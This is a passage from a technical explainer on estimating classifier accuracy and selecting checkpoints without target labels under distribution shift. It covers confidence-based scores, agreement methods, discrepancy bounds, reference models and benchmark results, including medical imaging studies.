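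Lin and colleagues applied the method to an older OpenAI language model, GPT-4.1, and to MATH, a set of high-school competition problems that was probably in the model's training data. One target domain contained the same problems with superficial changes, such as different numbers, and the other contained changes that required a different solution. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both, and more so for the second. Lin and colleagues computed the weights and $g$ from several representations of the text, including word-category counts and older language models. For the problems with a changed solution, most of these representations gave an average squared weight close to 1, which means they barely distinguished these problems from the originals, just as colour-only features don't distinguish between the circles and squares of the two domains. GPT-4.1's own representation did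 distinguish them, and it left the weakest omitted variables.

Someone without target labels has to guess how strong the omitted variables are. Lin and colleagues suggest removing some known features, measuring how strong those would have been as omitted variables, and using the result as a guide. They also trained models to minimise the estimated target loss plus the bound, so that the guess sets the strength of a regulariser. With a suitable guess, this gave better results in the target domain than the doubly robust estimate alone on two datasets. In the first, the task was to predict how positive a sentence seemed to readers, and the source and target differed in how positive the writer had meant it to be. The best value of $\rho\,C_Y\,C_D$ was about 0.8. In the second, the task was to detect hate speech on the social network Gab after training on Reddit comments, and the best value was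 about 0.06. Performance declined above these values, so a guess that suited the first dataset would have been far too pessimistic for the second.

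## Judging a model by its confidence and agreement on unlabelled data

Importance weighting and label-shift correction rely on an assumption about how the target domain differs from the source. Another group of label-free scores relies on one about how errors show in a model's predictions, for instance that the model is less confident when it is wrong, or that two models seldom make the same mistake. Most of these scores need little more than predictions on unlabelled inputs, and they estimate target accuracy if those inputs come from the target domain. If a camera has not yet taken any pictures, developers can only compute the scores on pictures from other cameras, which estimates accuracy on those cameras.

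### Average confidence

A classifier with $K$ classes gives an input $x$ a list of probabilities $p_1(x),\dots,p_K(x)$ that add up to 1. It predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its *confidence*. The simplest estimate of accuracy on $m$ target inputs is the average confidence,

$$\text{AC}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max_k\,p_k(x_i).$$

This works if the model is *calibrated* on the target domain, which means that it is right on 90% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.9, and likewise for other confidence levels. Developers can improve calibration on source data by *temperature scaling*, which divides the network's *logits* (the raw scores from which it computes its probabilities) by a constant chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out source data. Garg and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the average error of the estimate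 from 22.1 to 8.6 percentage points for natural shifts of a 200-class version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But a model that is calibrated on source data can still be overconfident in the target domain.

The *difference of confidences* is a simple correction that estimates target accuracy as the accuracy on held-out source data minus the fall in average confidence from source to target. Suppose a model has a source accuracy of 90%, and its average confidence is 95% on source data and 88% on target data. Average confidence alone gives an estimated target accuracy of 88%, while the difference of confidences gives $90-(95-88)=83\%$. The correction assumes that accuracy falls by one percentage point for every point that average confidence falls.

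*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why average confidence tends to be too optimistic. It estimates a model's error as the distance between the predicted probabilities and the model's own top predictions, which are the closest labels to those probabilities. A bias in the predictions therefore has no effect on the estimate. If a radar detector reports a ship in 10% of cases and there is a ship in 40%, its error is at least 30%, but its estimated error would be near zero if it were confident.

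Zang and colleagues tested this on radar echoes from the sea off Yantai in China. They trained eight detectors, each on one of 71 recordings made over three days, and estimated each detector's error on the other 70. Most recordings were easy, so they averaged the estimation errors within each range of true error, then averaged those results across the ranges. With two classes, average confidence was off by 32.2 percentage points and the difference of confidences by 31.5.

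Their own method was off by 3.8 points. It takes a list of labels with the same class frequencies as the training data and assigns one to each prediction so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. If half of the training labels are ships and a detector confidently reports no ship anywhere, half of the predictions must get a label that contradicts them, so the estimated error is 50%. The method relies on the class frequencies staying the same. If half of the labelled tissue patches contain tumour and only 5% of the unlabelled ones do, a perfect model gets an estimated error of 45%. Lu and colleagues had proposed a very similar method, called *confidence optimal transport*, in 2023.

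### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which uses confidence only to sort inputs. For the same model as above, it works as follows:

1. Measure the error on held-out source data. The model gets 900 of 1,000 images right, so its error is 10%.
2. Find the threshold $t$ below which 10% of these images fall. If the 100 least confident predictions all have a confidence under 0.72 and the other 900 do not, $t$ is 0.72.
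3. Count the target images below the threshold. If 1,150 of 5,000 have a confidence under 0.72, the estimated error is 23% and the estimated accuracy is 77%.

A variant replaces confidence with negative entropy, which takes all the class probabilities into account. After temperature scaling, this variant was off by 0.8 points on average for natural shifts of ImageNet, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. On four datasets where the target domain contained new kinds of the same classes, such as dog breeds missing from the training data, its average error was much higher, between 6.6 and 18.3 points.

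These tests varied the target dataset for a fixed model, whereas choosing a checkpoint means comparing models on a fixed dataset. Estimates that are ten points too high for every checkpoint still rank them correctly, but estimates that are two points too high for some and two points too low for others can put the wrong checkpoint first.

Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple task with a spurious feature, in which ATC estimates accuracy exactly. Suppose a model adds up points for shape and colour. Shape adds between 0.1 and 1.1 points to the correct class's total, with every value equally likely. Colour adds 0.5 points if it matches the shape and subtracts 0.5 if it doesn't. The model is right if the total is above zero, and its confidence grows with the distance from zero.

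When colour matches, totals lie between 0.6 and 1.6 and the model is always right. When colour misleads, they lie between −0.4 and 0.6, so the model is wrong on 40% of these images. If colour misleads on 10% of the source images, the source error is 4%. The least confident 4% of source images have totals between −0.2 and 0.2, so the threshold is 0.2 from zero. If colour misleads on half of the target images, the target error is 20%, and 20% of the target images are below the threshold. The threshold does not pick out the errors, since the model is right on half of the images below it and wrong on some above it. But the share of images below the threshold equals the error rate however often colour misleads.

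The estimate no longer matches the true error if the shapes are less clear in the target domain. If they give only 0.1 to 0.6 points, the true error is 40% and the estimate is 30%. The analysis also requires that colour sometimes misleads in the source domain. If it never does, the source error is zero and every threshold from 0 to 0.6 fits. The estimated target error can then be anything from 0 to 50%, depending on the threshold.

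### Entropy, class balance and clusters

For ranking checkpoints, a score need not be an estimate of accuracy at all. *Prediction entropy* measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are,

$$H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^K p_k\log p_k,$$

and a low average over the target inputs means confident predictions. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, point out that this fails if a model is confidently wrong, for instance because it puts every input into the same class. Even without such a collapse, entropy may not separate good checkpoints from mediocre ones. In one of their tasks, which went from photographs of household and office objects to artistic pictures of them, checkpoints with accuracies from 40% to 70% all had roughly the same entropy.

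The *information-maximisation score* penalises the collapse to one class. As Yang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?*, define it, the score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions:

$$M=H\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m p(x_i)\Big)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m H\big(p(x_i)\big).$$

The first term is large if the model uses all classes equally often, and the second is small if each prediction is confident.

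The *nuclear norm* rewards the same two properties. It is the sum of the singular values of the matrix $P$, whose rows are the predicted probabilities for each input. Singular values measure how far the rows extend in independent directions, so the sum is largest when the predictions are confident and fall into many classes. The norm began as a training objective, and Musgrave and colleagues proposed it as a score for choosing checkpoints. The table gives this score for four sets of predictions on 100 inputs with two classes.

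| Predictions | Average confidence | Average entropy | Information maximisation | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, 50 in each class | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 14.1 |
| Certain, 95 in one class and 5 in the other | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 12.0 |
| Certain, all in one class | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Probability 0.5 for both classes every time | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 7.1 |

Information maximisation and the nuclear norm both score the first row highest, so using them assumes the classes are about equally common. On hospital slides where 95% of the tissue is normal, a perfect model produces the second row, and a model that wrongly reports tumour in half of the patches would score higher. Shuffling a model's predictions among the inputs changes none of the four scores, because they depend on how many inputs the model puts in each class, not which ones.

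*Soft neighbourhood density* looks at a network's features instead of its predictions. It assumes that in a good model, target inputs of the same class have similar features and therefore form dense groups. With $f_i$ for the features of input $i$, scaled to length 1, the score is

$$\text{SND}=-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{j\ne i}q_{ij}\log q_{ij},\qquad q_{ij}=\frac{\exp(f_i\cdot f_j/\tau)}{\sum_{l\ne i}\exp(f_i\cdot f_l/\tau)}.$$

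The weights $q_{ij}$ measure how close input $j$ is to input $i$ compared with all the others, and a small $\tau$ concentrates them on the nearest ones. If 100 inputs form two tight groups of 50 that are far apart, each input has 49 equally close neighbours and the score is $\log 49$, or 3.9. If the network maps all 100 inputs to one point, the score rises to $\log 99$, or 4.6, although the network cannot distinguish any classes. Musgrave and colleagues identify this as the method's weakness.

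### Disagreement between training runs

A second training run with a different random seed gives another model with similar accuracy. Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2021 to use the share of target inputs on which the two models $f$ and $f'$ disagree as an estimate of the error of either:

$$\widehat{\text{error}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbf 1\{f(x_i)\ne f'(x_i)\}.$$

To see when this works, let $q_k(x)$ be the share of all possible training runs that predict class $k$ for the input $x$. Two random runs disagree on $x$ with probability $1-\sum_k q_k(x)^2$, and a random run is wrong with probability $1-\sum_k q_k(x)\,P(y=k\mid x)$. The two are equal if $q_k(x)=P(y=k\mid x)$ for every class $k$. For example, suppose that for each input in a group, 70% of runs predict A and 30% predict B, and that 70% of these inputs are A and the rest are B. Two runs disagree with probability $1-0.49-0.09=0.42$,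 and a run is wrong with probability $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$. But if all runs predict A for this group, they never disagree, even though the error is 30%.

Runs with the same training data, architecture and procedure can easily share errors in this way, as Zang and colleagues note. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives two cases for a pair of models that judge whether claims are true, with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of the claims. If the weaker model also makes every error the better one makes, both are wrong on 5%. The models disagree on 14% of the claims in the first case and only 5% in the second, though their accuracies are the same in both. Disagreement reveals nine tenths of the better model's errors in the first case and none in the second.

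In Garg and colleagues' tests on natural shifts of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, estimates of accuracy based on disagreement were off by 4.8 points, and those based on average confidence by 6.9. Disagreement was off by 24.4 points on handwritten digits and by 17.9 on Amazon product reviews, where average confidence was off by 2.4.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement between models in a way that does not require it to equal accuracy. Earlier work had found that the source and target accuracies of many different models often lie close to a straight line:

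$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{Acc}_T(f)\big)=a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{Acc}_S(f)\big)+b.$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where differences between models would otherwise look small. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. Fitting $a$ and $b$ to accuracies requires target labels. Baek and colleagues discovered that when accuracies lie on a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks lies on a line with almost the same $a$ and $b$:

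$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{Agr}_T(f,f')\big)=a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{Agr}_S(f,f')\big)+b.$$

Here $\text{Agr}$ is the share of inputs on which $f$ and $f'$ make the same prediction. Measuring it requires no labels, so one can fit the line to the agreement of many pairs, check the fit, and then apply the line to each model's source accuracy. The table shows some of the lines that Baek and colleagues found. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

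| Target domain | $a$: accuracy / agreement | $b$: accuracy / agreement | $R^2$: accuracy / agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.952 / 0.954 | −0.163 / −0.121 | 0.998 / 0.995 |
| New version of CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.768 / 0.839 | −0.287 / −0.226 | 0.999 / 0.996 |
| Hospital slides | 0.373 / 0.381 | 0.046 / 0.075 | 0.263 / 0.226 |
| Camera traps | 0.700 / 0.411 | −0.037 / −0.094 | 0.738 / 0.424 |

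For a network with a source accuracy of 60% on the satellite images, $\Phi^{-1}(0.6)=0.253$. The agreement line gives $0.954\times0.253-0.121=0.121$, which corresponds to a target accuracy of 54.8%. The accuracy line, which we could not know without labels, gives 53.1%. The lines differ more for CIFAR-10.2, where at a source accuracy of 95% the agreement line gives 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%. Where the linear relationship held, the estimates were off by at most two percentage points on average.

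If $a$ is positive and accuracies lie on the line, the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy also has the highest target accuracy, so ordinary source validation is enough to find it. In that case, the unlabelled data only help confirm that source validation is safe. On the hospital slides, models with the same source accuracy had widely varying target accuracies. The poor fit of the agreement line is a warning that source validation is unreliable there, but it doesn't show which checkpoint to choose instead.

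The relationship is an empirical regularity. Baek and colleagues observed it across checkpoints of the same run and across architectures, but the two lines did not match for random forests and other models that are not neural networks. As with any label-free estimate, the relationship cannot hold for every possible shift.

### Agreement with an ensemble

When there are many candidate models, *ensemble-based validation* (EnsV) uses their combined predictions as a reference. It averages their predicted probabilities for each target input, takes the class with the highest average as a pseudo-label, and picks the model that agrees with these pseudo-labels most often.

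The method assumes that the ensemble is more accurate than most of its members. Suppose five models are each right on 80% of the inputs in a two-class task, and their errors are independent. Their majority vote is right on 94%, so agreement with the vote is a fairly good substitute for accuracy. If all five make the same errors, the vote is right on only 80%, and all five agree with it on every input. A sixth model that avoided those errors would get a lower score than the other five.

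### The disagreement-discrepancy bound

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for a plausible way in which the model could be wrong, instead of relying on models that happen to exist. Write $\epsilon_S(h,h')$ and $\epsilon_T(h,h')$ for the shares of source and target inputs on which $h$ and $h'$ disagree. The *disagreement discrepancy* is the difference

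$$\Delta(h,h')=\epsilon_T(h,h')-\epsilon_S(h,h').$$

If $y^*$ is the rule that gives every input its correct label, a model's target error is exactly its source error plus $\Delta(h,y^*)$. We don't know $y^*$ in the target domain, so Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with a *critic*, a second classifier trained to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. With two classes, this amounts to ordinary training on the model's own predictions, with the predictions on target inputs reversed. They train several critics and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

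With $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target inputs, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\hat\epsilon_S(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}.$$

Suppose a model's source error is 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 28% of target inputs. The discrepancy is 25 points, so the bound is 30% before the last term, which allows for chance. With 1,000 inputs from each domain and $\delta=0.01$, this term adds 10.7 points.

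The bound assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct labels. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because the critic is trained to make this particular model fail, whereas the correct labels were not chosen for that purpose. However, the critic must not be too flexible. If it could recognise the target cameras by their backgrounds, it could agree with the model on every source picture and disagree on every target picture, and the bound would always be 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore use linear critics that take only the network's features or its logits as input. Logits give a tighter bound but contain less information.

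*Domain-adversarial* training can also limit the critic's discrepancy, because it makes it hard to tell from a network's features which domain an input came from. Inputs on which the critic and the model disagree are more likely to come from the target domain. If the critic has discrepancy $\Delta$, using disagreement to guess the domain gives an accuracy of $(1+\Delta)/2$ on equal numbers of source and target inputs. So if no linear classifier on the features can identify the domain with more than 55% accuracy, no linear critic can reach a discrepancy above ten points, whatever the model's true error is.

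*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) proposes a version that is less pessimistic when the domains overlap. Where source and target inputs are alike, the original critic is trained to both agree and disagree with the model on the same kind of input. Mishra and Liu train a domain classifier and weight each target input by its estimated probability of coming from the target domain, so disagreement on inputs that look like source data counts for little in the critic's training. They compared both bounds with older estimators on several image datasets and one text dataset. An estimate counts as safe if it does not exceed the true accuracy.

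| Method | Average error (points) | Safe estimates | Safe after domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% | 3% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 16% | 2% |
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% | 20% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 7.0 | 25% | 18% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg's bound (logits) | 15.3 | 99% | 75% |
| Mishra and Liu's bound (logits) | 11.9 | 93% | 73% |

ATC was still the most accurate of these methods in 2025, but it overstated the model's accuracy in about seven cases out of ten. The bounds are less accurate on average but overstate accuracy much less often. Their reliability also depends on how well the critic is trained. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that an unsuitable loss function can make the critic miss the largest discrepancy. The bound is then too tight and may be false.

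### Models that share a spurious feature

The circles and squares, with 250 target images of each of the four kinds, are a hard test for all these scores. Suppose that nine of ten checkpoints classify images by colour and one by shape, which determines the correct label, and that all ten are completely certain of every prediction.

| | Each colour checkpoint | The shape checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
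| True target accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Average confidence | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy estimated by ATC | 100% | 100% |
| Average entropy | 0 | 0 |
| Information maximisation | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Nuclear norm | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| Average agreement with the other nine | 94% | 50% |
| Agreement with the ensemble (EnsV) | 100% | 50% |
| Lowest accuracy under the discrepancy bound, for a critic that can use shape and colour | 50% | 50% |

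All ten checkpoints have the same confidence-based scores, so choosing by confidence would be random. Choosing by agreement would be worse than random, because it rules out the shape checkpoint, the only one that is right. The other nine agree on every image, so without the shape checkpoint, the error estimated from disagreement would be zero.

The discrepancy bound correctly warns that the colour checkpoints' error on the target images could be 50%, because a critic that classifies by shape agrees with them on every source image and disagrees on half of the target images. But it gives the same warning for the shape checkpoint, because a critic can classify by colour. The warning for the colour checkpoints also disappears if the network's features record only colour, because a critic that uses only those features cannot learn to classify by shape.

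Real networks are rarely this extreme, and Garg and colleagues show that confidence can be informative about a model that uses both features. How often models share a spurious feature depends on the training procedure. Colour dominated in every one of Scimeca and colleagues' networks, across ten random starts, so more runs of the same kind would not have helped. But D'Amour and colleagues found models that differed only in the random seed and behaved very differently outside the source domain. Disagreement is useful in such cases because if two models disagree on half of the target inputs, their error rates add up to at least 50%, so at least one is wrong on a quarter or more.

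### An outside reference model

One way to break such a tie is to bring in a model that was not trained on the same source data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (June 2026) do this in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, with a method called Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP). Their reference models are CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on captioned images from many sources. These models classify an image by comparing it with the class names, so they need no training on the task.

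FRAP estimates the accuracy of a given model, the *base model*, in four steps:

1. It rescales the reference's predictions, which are nearly uniform at first, with a temperature. It chooses the temperature that makes them most similar overall to the base model's predictions on the unlabelled target images.
2. For each image, it averages the two sets of predicted probabilities, weighting each model by its confidence.
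3. It multiplies the base model's probability for each class by the averaged probability for that class, and adds up the results. The sum is high if the base model is confident and the reference agrees with it.
4. It sets a threshold on held-out source data, as in ATC, and takes the share of target images below the threshold as the estimated error.

Suppose the base model gives class A a probability of 0.9 and class B 0.1, while the reference gives A 0.3 and B 0.7. The weights are $0.9/1.6=0.56$ and $0.7/1.6=0.44$, so the averaged probabilities are 0.64 for A and 0.36 for B. The score is $0.9\times0.64+0.1\times0.36=0.61$. If the reference had favoured A by 0.7 to 0.3, the score would have been 0.75.

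Unlike the other scores, this one uses the class names. In the circles and squares example, the names "circle" and "square" show that the task is to sort by shape, which the source images alone do not show. On blue circles and red squares, a reference that recognises shapes would lower the score of a checkpoint that sorts by colour. The reference could not help if the classes were called A and B.

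Li and colleagues compared FRAP with older estimators on ten image datasets, using checkpoints from different stages of training and from three random seeds. The table gives average errors over 18 groups of shifts.

| Method | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| FRAP with SigLIP, fixed temperature | 5.65 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 |
| Confidence optimal transport with a threshold | 6.72 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 7.32 |
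| Confidence optimal transport | 7.65 |
| FRAP with random predictions as the reference | 8.10 |
| ATC | 8.45 |
| SigLIP's predictions as pseudo-labels | 9.21 |
| CLIP's predictions as pseudo-labels | 10.32 |
| Average confidence | 12.30 |
| Difference of confidences | 12.70 |
| Disagreement between two runs | 14.87 |

The reference helped less than the ranking suggests. Replacing CLIP's predictions with random ones raised the error by only 1.6 points, so most of FRAP's accuracy comes from the base model's own confidence and the threshold. FRAP with CLIP beat the best older method by 0.2 points on average, and the results varied greatly between datasets. Its error was 2.1 points on a natural shift of CIFAR-10, against 12.0 for ATC, but 10.0 points on artificially corrupted images from a 200-class version of ImageNet, against 3.4 for ATC. Li and colleagues attribute the weak results to the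 limits of the reference model and leave open how to choose a good one.

An outside reference may also share the base model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Shared developers and architectures explain only part of this. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, about 22% of the test.

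## How well checkpoints are chosen without target labels

People may use a label-free score to estimate a checkpoint's accuracy, rank all the checkpoints, or pick a single good one. A score can do one of these well and another badly, as three invented scores for the same five checkpoints illustrate. Spearman's *rank correlation* compares the checkpoints' order by score with their order by true accuracy. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

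| | True accuracy | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 60% | 62% | 40% | 75% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 70% | 72% | 50% | 70% |
| Checkpoint 3 | 75% | 76% | 55% | 65% |
| Checkpoint 4 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 60% |
| Checkpoint 5 | 85% | 82% | 65% | 90% |
| Average error (points) | | 2.2 | 20 | 10 |
| Rank correlation | | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Selection gap (points) | | 5 | 0 | 0 |

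Score A gives by far the best estimates of performance, but it is the only score that picks the wrong checkpoint. Score C ranks the best checkpoint first and the other four in reverse order, which does no harm if the developer uses only the top one. A developer who has already decided to deploy a model only needs the top-ranked checkpoint to be a good choice, but a hospital that must decide whether any model is good enough needs an estimate of how well it performs.

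### Tuning on target labels

Benchmarks for distribution shift include target labels so that researchers can report accuracy. Musgrave and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that most papers on adaptation (training on labelled source data together with unlabelled target data) also used those labels to choose checkpoints. These papers therefore reported accuracy under oracle selection, which nobody can count on in deployment. The practice also favours methods with many hyperparameters, because they produce more varied checkpoints, and the best of a varied set tends to be better even if the typical one is not.

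In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) compared adaptation algorithms on equal terms. Even with oracle selection, which uses target labels, the algorithms differed less than earlier papers had suggested. Selecting without labels reduced accuracy by much more than the differences between algorithms. In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) attributed over-optimism about the field's progress to tuning on test labels. They found that accuracy under label-free selection was often worse than expected, though some scores previously untried for this purpose did better than the established ones.

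### A million checkpoints

For their 2022 benchmark, Musgrave and colleagues ran ten adaptation algorithms with 100 random hyperparameter settings each and saved 20 checkpoints per run. They did this for 31 pairs of source and target domains, then repeated it for 19 of those pairs with features from a second layer of the network, which made 50 sets of runs. They compared 35 variants of label-free scores on the resulting $10\times100\times20\times50=1{,}000{,}000$ checkpoints.

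They did not use ordinary rank correlation, because it gives every checkpoint the same weight. Suppose a score ranks all checkpoints perfectly, except that its highest value goes to a model with an accuracy of 0%. The correlation is close to 1, but the score is useless for selection. Musgrave and colleagues therefore gave checkpoint $i$ the weight

$$w_i=\max\left(\frac{r_i^{\text{score}}}{r_{\max}^{\text{score}}},\;\frac{r_i^{\text{accuracy}}}{r_{\max}^{\text{accuracy}}}\right)^2,$$

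where the ranks $r$ count upwards from the worst checkpoint. A checkpoint at the top of either ranking has a weight of 1, and one in the middle of both has a weight of 0.25. The change matters a great deal for entropy. In the task where checkpoints with accuracies from 40% to 70% all had roughly the same entropy, the ordinary correlation was 0.85 and the weighted one 0.25.

For each algorithm, Musgrave and colleagues identified the score with the highest weighted correlation and measured its selection gap. The gap was between 1.7 and 2.7 points for four of the algorithms and between 3.3 and 6.3 points for the other six. For those six, the best score was accuracy on held-out source data, which uses no target inputs. A developer without target labels can expect larger gaps, because Musgrave and colleagues used those labels to find the best score for each algorithm.

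The averages also hide the fact that selecting by source accuracy can favour the model from before adaptation. Every training run started from a model already trained on the source domain, and adaptation usually lowers such a model's source accuracy slightly. On DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches in 126 classes, source accuracy ranked most checkpoints sensibly but put the unadapted starting model first. With domain-adversarial training, the best checkpoints averaged 57.2% accuracy across the twelve DomainNet tasks, against 50.3% for the starting models. Selection by source accuracy picked the starting models and lost the whole gain. In a task that went from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds, picking the starting model gave an accuracy of 57.6% instead of 92.2%.

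Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024), in *SKADA-Bench*, extended the comparison from images to text, tables and brain signals, with 51 real shifts. They mainly studied methods that do not train a deep network, such as reweighting the source data or transforming them to resemble the target data. The score that correlated best with target accuracy was *circular validation*, which works in three steps:

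1. Adapt a model from the source to the target domain and let it label the target inputs.
2. Treat these pseudo-labels as true and adapt a second model from the target back to the source.
3. Measure how often the second model recovers the true source labels.

The correlation with target accuracy was 0.71 for circular validation, 0.56 for importance weighting, and 0.34 for MixVal, a newer score that tests a model on mixtures of target inputs. It was at most 0.06 for entropy, soft neighbourhood density and DEV. The two best scores were still unreliable, since values close to 1 occurred with target accuracies anywhere from 50% to 100%. One reason is that errors can cancel out in circular validation. If the first model swaps cats and dogs throughout and the second swaps them back, the score is perfect.

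These correlations also pool all the datasets, so a score can correlate with accuracy just by being higher on easy datasets than on hard ones. That doesn't help anyone choose a model for one dataset. Some methods lost up to ten points of accuracy compared with selection by target labels. Lalou and colleagues suspect that these methods have more hyperparameters or are more sensitive to them. Circular validation doubles the training time, so they did not try it on deep networks.

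### Eleven medical scenarios

*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) tested selection under conditions close to those of a hospital. The models had to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, pneumonia in chest X-rays or glaucoma in images of the eye. Nine datasets gave eleven scenarios. The source and target data came from different institutions or patient groups in nine of these, and from two imaging techniques in the two eye scenarios.

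Xiong and colleagues ran ten adaptation algorithms, two of them designed for medical images, at three adaptation strengths and saved 50 checkpoints per run. Repeating runs with other data splits or random seeds brought the total to over 80,000 checkpoints. They computed 13 label-free scores for each checkpoint and used each score to choose among the checkpoints of all the algorithms together, since a hospital would have to choose the algorithm too. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on sick people and the accuracy on healthy people, which is 50% for a model that gives everyone the same diagnosis.

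With oracle selection, accuracy averaged 84.5% over the eleven scenarios, close to the 87.5% of models trained on labelled target data. Checkpoints chosen by the best score in each scenario averaged 78.2%. The selection gap averaged 6.4 points and was 10.6 points in a transfer from a general collection of chest X-rays to one of children. Across four types of network, the gap in that scenario ranged from 6.1 to 10.6 points. These figures overstate how well the scores work, because the best score differed between scenarios and Xiong and colleagues could identify it only with target labels.

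On the other hand, chance probably inflates the oracle's accuracy on the brain scans, because the oracle picked the best of more than 1,000 checkpoints on about 100 scans and its reported accuracy comes from the same scans. An accuracy of 88% on 100 scans has a standard error of about three points. Chance cannot explain the whole gap, which averaged 7.3 points on the brain scans and 5.6 points on the chest and eye images, because the chest and eye datasets contain thousands of images.

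A score's reliability changes with the algorithm and the scenario. In one of the eye scenarios, the nuclear norm had a rank correlation with target accuracy of 0.88 for checkpoints from one adversarial algorithm and −0.42 for checkpoints from an algorithm that trains on pseudo-labels, although the target images were the same. A negative correlation means that checkpoints with better scores tend to have lower target accuracy. Another score, ClassAMI, compares a model's predictions with clusters of similar features. For checkpoints from a single algorithm, its correlation was 0.53 in a brain scenario and −0.51 in an eye scenario.

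Choosing across algorithms was harder still. In a transfer between two sets of brain scans, the loss on held-out source data had a correlation of 0.57 with target accuracy among checkpoints from one algorithm. The correlation fell to −0.04 when Xiong and colleagues pooled the ten best-scoring checkpoints from each algorithm. Part of that fall came from the narrower range of scores, which shrinks a correlation, but a developer has to choose among these high-scoring checkpoints. In the same scenario, ClassAMI had a higher correlation than information maximisation (0.24 against 0.16) but picked a less accurate checkpoint (81.0% against 83.2%).

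Xiong and colleagues tried two ways to narrow the gap. In the first, they used each score to choose a checkpoint from each algorithm, then averaged the predictions of all the chosen checkpoints. In the second, they labelled a small random sample of the target data (5 to 25 brain scans, or 1% to 5% of the other images) and chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on that sample. The table gives average accuracies.

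| | Brain scans (5 scenarios) | Chest and eye images (6) | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score for each scenario | 85.2% | 72.3% | 78.2% |
| Ensemble | 87.6% | 70.1% | 78.0% |
| Smallest labelling budget | 79.0% | 71.3% | 74.8% |
| Largest labelling budget | 84.6% | 75.3% | 79.5% |
| Oracle selection | 92.5% | 77.9% | 84.5% |

The ensemble needed no target labels, and it beat the best score in eight of the eleven scenarios. One failure, on the shift between two sets of chest X-rays, lowered its average. It reached 55.1% there, while the best score reached 74.9%. Averaging helps only if most of the checkpoints in the ensemble are reasonably good. It also takes a lot of computation, because the hospital has to train many models and run them all on every new image.

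Labels on five scans were little help in choosing a checkpoint because so many checkpoints tied. A checkpoint with a true accuracy of 80% gets all five right with probability 0.33, so among hundreds of mediocre checkpoints, many will have a perfect score. With 25 scans, that probability falls to 0.004. Even so, the ensemble did three points better on the brain scans than selection with 25 labels. On the chest and eye images, where 5% of the data can mean hundreds of labels, selection with the largest label budget did five points better than the ensemble.

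### More favourable results

A month earlier, the same group had proposed a method that turns an ensemble back into a single model. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, call it two-level agreement:

1. Each of the 13 scores nominates one checkpoint from each algorithm. With nine algorithms, this gives 117 nominations.
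2. The method averages the predicted probabilities of the nominated checkpoints for every target image and takes the most probable class as a pseudo-label.
3. It selects the checkpoint, nominated or not, that agrees best with these pseudo-labels, averaged over the classes.

EnsV, described in the preceding section, also selects by agreement with an ensemble, but its ensemble includes every candidate checkpoint. Two-level agreement uses the scores to remove poor checkpoints first, and gives each algorithm the same number of votes.

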